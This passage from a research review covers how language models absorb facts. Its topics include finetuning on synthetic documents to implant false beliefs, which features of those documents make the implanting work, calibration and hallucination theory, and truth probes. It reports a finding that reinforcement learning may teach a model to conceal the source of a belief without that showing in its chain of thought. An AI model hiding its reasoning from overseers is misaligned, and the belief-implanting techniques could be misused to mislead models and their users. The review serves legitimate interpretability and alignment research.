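| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Detected |
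| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Only in part | Detected |

Models trained on the obvious falsehoods behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether that model believes the law therefore depends on the task.

Longer reasoning hardly helped the model reject the false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of them and let it write chains of thought of up to about 1,200 tokens. In one chain of thought, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion, true or false, after stating it.

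Passing an ordinary truth probe is weak evidence of belief. The probe also classified most of the prompted false facts as true, even though the model often abandoned them under pressure. The stricter probe has the opposite weakness, because it may have picked up on the documents' writing style. They contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Consistency, variety and plausibility

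To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues began with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents agree with the description of the false world, or state its claims more directly, substantially strengthened the belief. Making them look more realistic had much less effect. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic.

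Style and tags did matter in the two studies of sources, but those studies made sources disagree about new facts, so a model could improve its predictions by learning which sources to follow. There was no such disagreement among Slocum and colleagues' documents, which all supported the same false fact. Their model did have contrary knowledge from pretraining, so it's somewhat surprising that famous names didn't help overcome it. But the 40,000 documents may have been so effective that credibility could add little.

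With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but varied documents worked much better on related tasks. This agrees with the results on rewriting, and may explain why these models could reason with new facts while Dai and colleagues' models, which saw each fact in a single question, mostly could not.

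The best predictor of success was how plausible the model found the false fact beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the original model a choice between the true and false versions and recording the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. For most facts, belief appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but using more documents helped with the obvious falsehoods.

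### Believing a prompt or going along with it

A model may repeat a false fact in its prompt because it treats the fact as true or as an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to separate these two explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge.

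The belief rate counts a response only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as the fact's source, even in its chain of thought. On simple questions about unfamiliar facts, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes followed the tagged fact too, which a test of its answers alone would have counted as belief, but in those cases it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from.

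Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words they make more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed an answer. In the original model, these words were prominent when the answer was based on a false fact in the tag. After training, they were no more prominent for a false fact than for a true one. This is evidence against playacting, but the test can't detect playacting that leaves no such words in the activations.

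When challenged repeatedly, the trained model still abandoned the claim more often than models fine-tuned on documents about that particular fact. A model that passes one test of belief may therefore fail another, as Slocum and colleagues had also found.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose on most tests, but they warn that the training makes this rate harder to trust. The model may have learned only not to reveal its source. Its chain of thought can't be used to tell whether this happened, because the reward covered that too.

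### Is there any sensitivity to truth itself?

Three things explain most of these results: how often a claim appears in the training text, how well it agrees with other text, and how well it fits what the model has already learned. When the training text contained two coherent sets of solutions, models favored the more frequent one. They followed the newspapers and tags whose claims agreed with other text. Prior knowledge kept models from adopting false claims about the inverse square law of gravity, but not about why Roman concrete lasts.

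A model may resist obvious falsehoods about gravity because it has read the correct law many times, in texts that agree with each other, rather than because it is sensitive to truth. A popular myth with equally strong support might be just as hard to correct. To test this, researchers could train one model on documents that correct a myth most web pages repeat, and another on documents that introduce a new falsehood that is initially as plausible to the model as the correction. If the correction succeeded more easily with the same number of equally consistent documents, frequency and plausibility would not be enough to explain the difference. None of these studies made that comparison.

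The best candidate for a preference beyond the three is an exception in Krestnikov's results. When a false rule added the same constant to the first product in every problem, the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The false rule was coherent, each problem had only one possible error, and the true and false solutions were almost equally long and equally common. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One possible explanation is that multiplication was inconsistent within the false solutions, because the rule changed only the first product and left the others correct. If so, the exception would be another effect of coherence.

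Coherence is often good evidence of truth, so a model that relies on it is not necessarily indifferent to truth in a worrying sense. Historians also compare independent accounts of events they can't observe. Suppose two independent sources are each right half the time and, when wrong, each picks one of the same four errors at random. Both are right with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both make the same error with a probability of 4 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.0625. When they agree, they are therefore right 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 80% of the time.

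True claims also have to fit many other true claims, which makes a false system hard to keep consistent. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, the training text included steps that checked answers, so a false rule led to conflicts elsewhere. The correct solution then won 60% to 71% of pairwise comparisons, compared with about half without the checks. This result is only suggestive because he did not calculate the correct solution's share of the probability.

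The calculation for two sources holds only if they are independent. If the second copied the first, their agreement adds no evidence, and the shared answer is still right only half the time. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents all came from one invented description, yet training on them overturned beliefs the model had formed from text by separate human writers. A model would have to recognize when thousands of texts repeat a single source, and count them as one, to use coherence as well as a careful historian does.

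## Whether models can tell which of their answers are true

A model that relies on agreement between texts will learn some false claims along with the true ones. These errors would do less harm if there were some sign of which answers are wrong. Researchers have looked for one in the model's confidence in its answers, its assessments of answers proposed by others, and its internal activations.

### Confidence and accuracy

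A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The table shows made-up results for two models that each answered 100 questions at each of three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 45 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 95 | 75 |

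Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0 for the first model and about 0.18 for the second. But a low error doesn't make confidence informative. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

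*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models write an answer and then judge whether it was true, using the probability a model gave to the word "True" as a measure of its confidence. This measure, now known as P(True), partly predicted whether the answer was right.

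Pretraining encourages calibration because the average prediction penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation is right. Suppose that one of two possible continuations is right 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A model that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 1.35 bits, because its penalty is much larger than the first model's when the other continuation is right.

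Later training replaces this penalty with other goals. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam but less so after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that this kind of training favors confidence because human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. The GPT-4 charts date from 2023 and cover one model and one kind of question, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

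A model's confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave models short texts and asked whether a label such as "contradiction" applied, and separately whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When they were read from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, their sum was off by 0.29 on average, and the model answered no to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the sum was off by 0.12 on average. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, it was off by 0.06. Everything the models needed was in the prompt, so a lack of stored facts doesn't explain the inconsistency.

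### Comparing two likelihoods

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoid asking the model for a verdict. They measure how probable a model finds a claim after a phrase that introduces it as factual, and again after one that introduces it as non-factual:

evidence = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual)

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence))

The second formula assumes that true and false claims are equally common. The logarithms are averages per token. If a claim scores −2.0 under the factual introduction and −2.3 under the other, the evidence is 0.3 and the confidence is 57%. A rare name makes a claim improbable under both introductions, but the subtraction cancels that effect.

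Srey and colleagues prove that this cancellation limits the calibration error, using a squared version of the measure above. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same average, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the calibration error is at most s/(2√2) × √(1 − ρ). For s = 1, this limit falls from 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated to 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

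On 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, the method had an average calibration error of 0.115, compared with 0.129 for the next best method and 0.339 for P(True). But in English, two simpler methods had lower errors. The comparison is also somewhat arbitrary, because some competing scores aren't probabilities and the researchers had to rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

The method had its lowest calibration errors, about 0.06, in Hindi and Thai, where it could barely separate true claims from false ones. Its AUROC was 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, compared with 0.78 in English. A forecaster who always gives the average can likewise be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always giving 50% confidence scores 0.25, while the new method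 scored 0.248 in Hindi and 0.231 in English. It ranks English claims fairly well, but its confidence is only slightly more informative than a constant 50%, probably in part because averaging over tokens keeps the evidence close to zero.

### Why facts seen once lead to errors

Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated pretrained model has to make up some facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new (the Good-Turing estimate). So about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.

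A model that imitates such text must also state birthdays for new people about 20% of the time. If it stated only birthdays it had seen, it would state them more often than real text does, and so would be miscalibrated. It has no information about the new people's birthdays, so it will get about 364 out of 365 of them wrong, which makes its overall error rate close to 20%. The facts seen once matter because they indicate how many people have birthdays the model has never seen.

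Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They assume that each question has one right answer, which follows no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where W is the number of wrong answers to a question and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 19% of birthday questions when N is a billion, but only 8% when N is a million.

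More generally, they show that any language model's error rate when it generates statements is at least twice its error rate when it sorts an equal mix of true and false ones, apart from small terms and miscalibration. Here, sorting means accepting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If a model sorts right and wrong birthdays no better than chance, it will missort half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

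The theorem does not make errors inevitable in a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because it doesn't imitate its training text. Their result explains why pretraining alone isn't enough to prevent errors.

The size of the floor is also uncertain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound is uninformative for a large enough body of training text without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the bound on trained models, but the weights of its terms varied so much between models and datasets that the study drew only qualitative conclusions. A 20% share of facts seen once therefore does not necessarily mean an error rate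 of exactly 20%.

In practice, most errors may have other causes. The floor on errors applies even to a model that retains every fact after one exposure, but the experiments on exposure found that models need many exposures to learn a fact. Models also invent references to scientific articles, although most real articles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for those errors and mention limited capacity as one possible cause.

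### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues separately explain why models keep guessing after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of scoring.

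They propose a rule that takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and tells the model the value of t. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A model that is 70% sure gains an average of 0.4 points by answering when t is 0.5, but loses 2 points when t is 0.9.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what the scoring rewards, not how much benchmark scores influence developers. Some Claude and GPT-5 models have high refusal rates, which shows that developers can train against guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised paper in *Nature* (2026), still attributes hallucinations to both next-word prediction and this kind of scoring.

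### Recognizing an answer and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether language models can recognize facts they can't recall, as people often can with names. They fine-tuned eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts in ten wordings each, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After each training pass, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. The score for judging averages the share of true proposals accepted and the share of false ones rejected, so a model that always answers yes gets 50%.

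All eight models learned to check answers before they could recall them. The gap usually closed with more training, but never for the smallest Phi model, and it was not visible in the training loss. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, recall collapsed, while checking declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

Models may learn to check answers before they can produce them simply because checking is easier. Suppose a model gives the right cure a probability of 10% and a popular wrong one 20%, and spreads the remaining 70% over 998 others. Its most likely answer is wrong, but it still gives the right cure more than 100 times the probability of almost any other wrong one. This partial knowledge lets it reject most false proposals even though it can't yet produce the right answer.

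Davidson and colleagues then tested released models on closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The table shows average scores in percent. The last column is the calculated score a model would get for checking facts if it correctly judged every fact it could recall and guessed on the rest.

| Model | Recall | Checking | Checking, if guessing on the rest |
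|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |

Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 28 points for GPT 5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these gaps disappear after correcting for guessing. So the results don't show that large models, on average, recognize facts they can't recall.

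The averages could still hide a gap on moderately rare facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. It therefore averaged 84% on checking, compared with the 75% it would have averaged by guessing whenever it couldn't recall the score. The researchers imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model checks each claim and its two verdicts are independent, it will support only Alice 70% of the time, only Bob 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

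Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its recall at 45% and made it accept both true and false proposals more often. Gekhman and colleagues found that a chain of thought improves recall by bringing up related facts, but a closing price or a lottery draw has few related facts that could help.

Some of a model's knowledge may never appear in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scored right and wrong answers to the same question both by the probability the model gave them and by a probe of the model's activations. It measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher. In three open models, the probe revealed about 40% more knowledge than the probabilities did. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.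 But such a probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so part of its advantage may come from the labels.

### Finding a direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that large models represent the truth of simple statements along a roughly straight line in the space of activations. One way to find the direction of this line is to take a set of short statements, such as sentences that place a city in a country, and subtract the average activations for the false ones from the average for the true ones. Hong and colleagues used the same method for reasoning and memory questions. To score a new statement, researchers multiply its activations by this direction, number by number, and add up the products. The statement counts as true if its score is higher than the score of the midpoint between the two averages.

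For example, if true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 0), the direction is (2, 1). The midpoint, (2, 0.5), scores 4.5. A new statement with activations (2, 2) scores 6, which is higher, so the probe classifies it as true.

Such a probe is more convincing if it also works on subjects it wasn't trained on, and Marks and Tegmark found that theirs often did. But later studies, reviewed in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), found that the direction can change with the layer, the type and complexity of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. Some false answers also produce activations much like those of successful recall.

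Lu asks a more basic question, which is whether these probes detect that an answer is true or that the model thinks it is. The two usually agree, so he looked for cases where they don't. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors eight times each. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. He kept only confident verdicts, which gave four groups:

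| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A probe for truth should score group B above group C, while a probe for the model's own judgement should do the opposite. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before he asked for a verdict. Using the average activations of each group, he then computed

judgement direction = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

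correctness direction = ½ × [(A − C) + (B − D)]

In all four models, the judgement direction from mathematics also worked on film questions, and the one from film questions worked on mathematics. The correctness direction never transferred between subjects, and its scores on the other subject tended to be slightly worse than chance. In all eight comparisons between subjects, even a direction computed only from the labels "right" and "wrong", without the model's verdicts, ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected.

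The study covers only questions that a model sometimes gets wrong and judges confidently, so it doesn't show how often probes fail in ordinary use. A probe that reads a model's judgement will usually be right when that judgement is good, but it can't detect an error that the model confidently judges to be true.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to test whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to believe what that person believed. A model playing Darwin, for instance, may assert that light travels through a luminiferous aether. The researchers trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

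The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of fine-tuning. Persona training used 300 answers in a character's style. Character training also had the model describe itself as the character. The third kind produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model harmful much more broadly.

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in reasoning |
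|---|---|---|---|
| Persona training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona training made the model speak in character almost every time but barely changed the probe's reading. The emergent misalignment figures are not fully comparable, because that model was tested on different claims and its probe score covers only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Still, both the probe and the behavioral tests indicate that role-play after light training is mostly superficial. Lu's finding does little to weaken this conclusion, because a probe that measures the model's judgement is the right tool for studying its beliefs.

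### Common, rare, changed and misbelieved facts

Models judge common facts best. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged more than 90% of the claims about the S&P 500 correctly. But they tended to make the same errors. Both rejected the same true value 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and both accepted the same false one 3.3 times as often. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

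Some models can recognize when they don't know a rare fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to recall lottery numbers more often than basketball scores, and basketball scores more often than stock prices, so it declined more often on subjects it knew less well. But no model that Davidson and colleagues tested ever declined to check a proposed answer. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts often match the records they come from. A user who asks a model to check an answer may therefore miss a warning that they would have received if they had asked for the answer itself.

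Models can also keep accepting an answer after the fact has changed. When Davidson and colleagues gave their invented facts new answers and trained the models on them, the models gave the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. The training text did not include any statement that the old answers no longer held, and real news reports often leave this out too. The released models made a similar mistake with the weekly US song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. That may be ordinary confusion about dates, since a song often stays near the same rank for several weeks.

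The evidence is thinnest for widely held misconceptions, which are the errors a model would be least likely to detect. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training after pretraining reduces some of them. Lu also tested his directions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common myth, and again only the judgement direction carried over reliably. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, false claims that people once believed scored 0.43 after persona training, only 0.05 higher than before, so they had probably scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may respond partly to how often people have made a claim. If a model has learned a myth from thousands of texts, its confidence, its verdict and its activations could all indicate that the myth is true. To find such an error, someone has to check the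 answer against a source outside the model.
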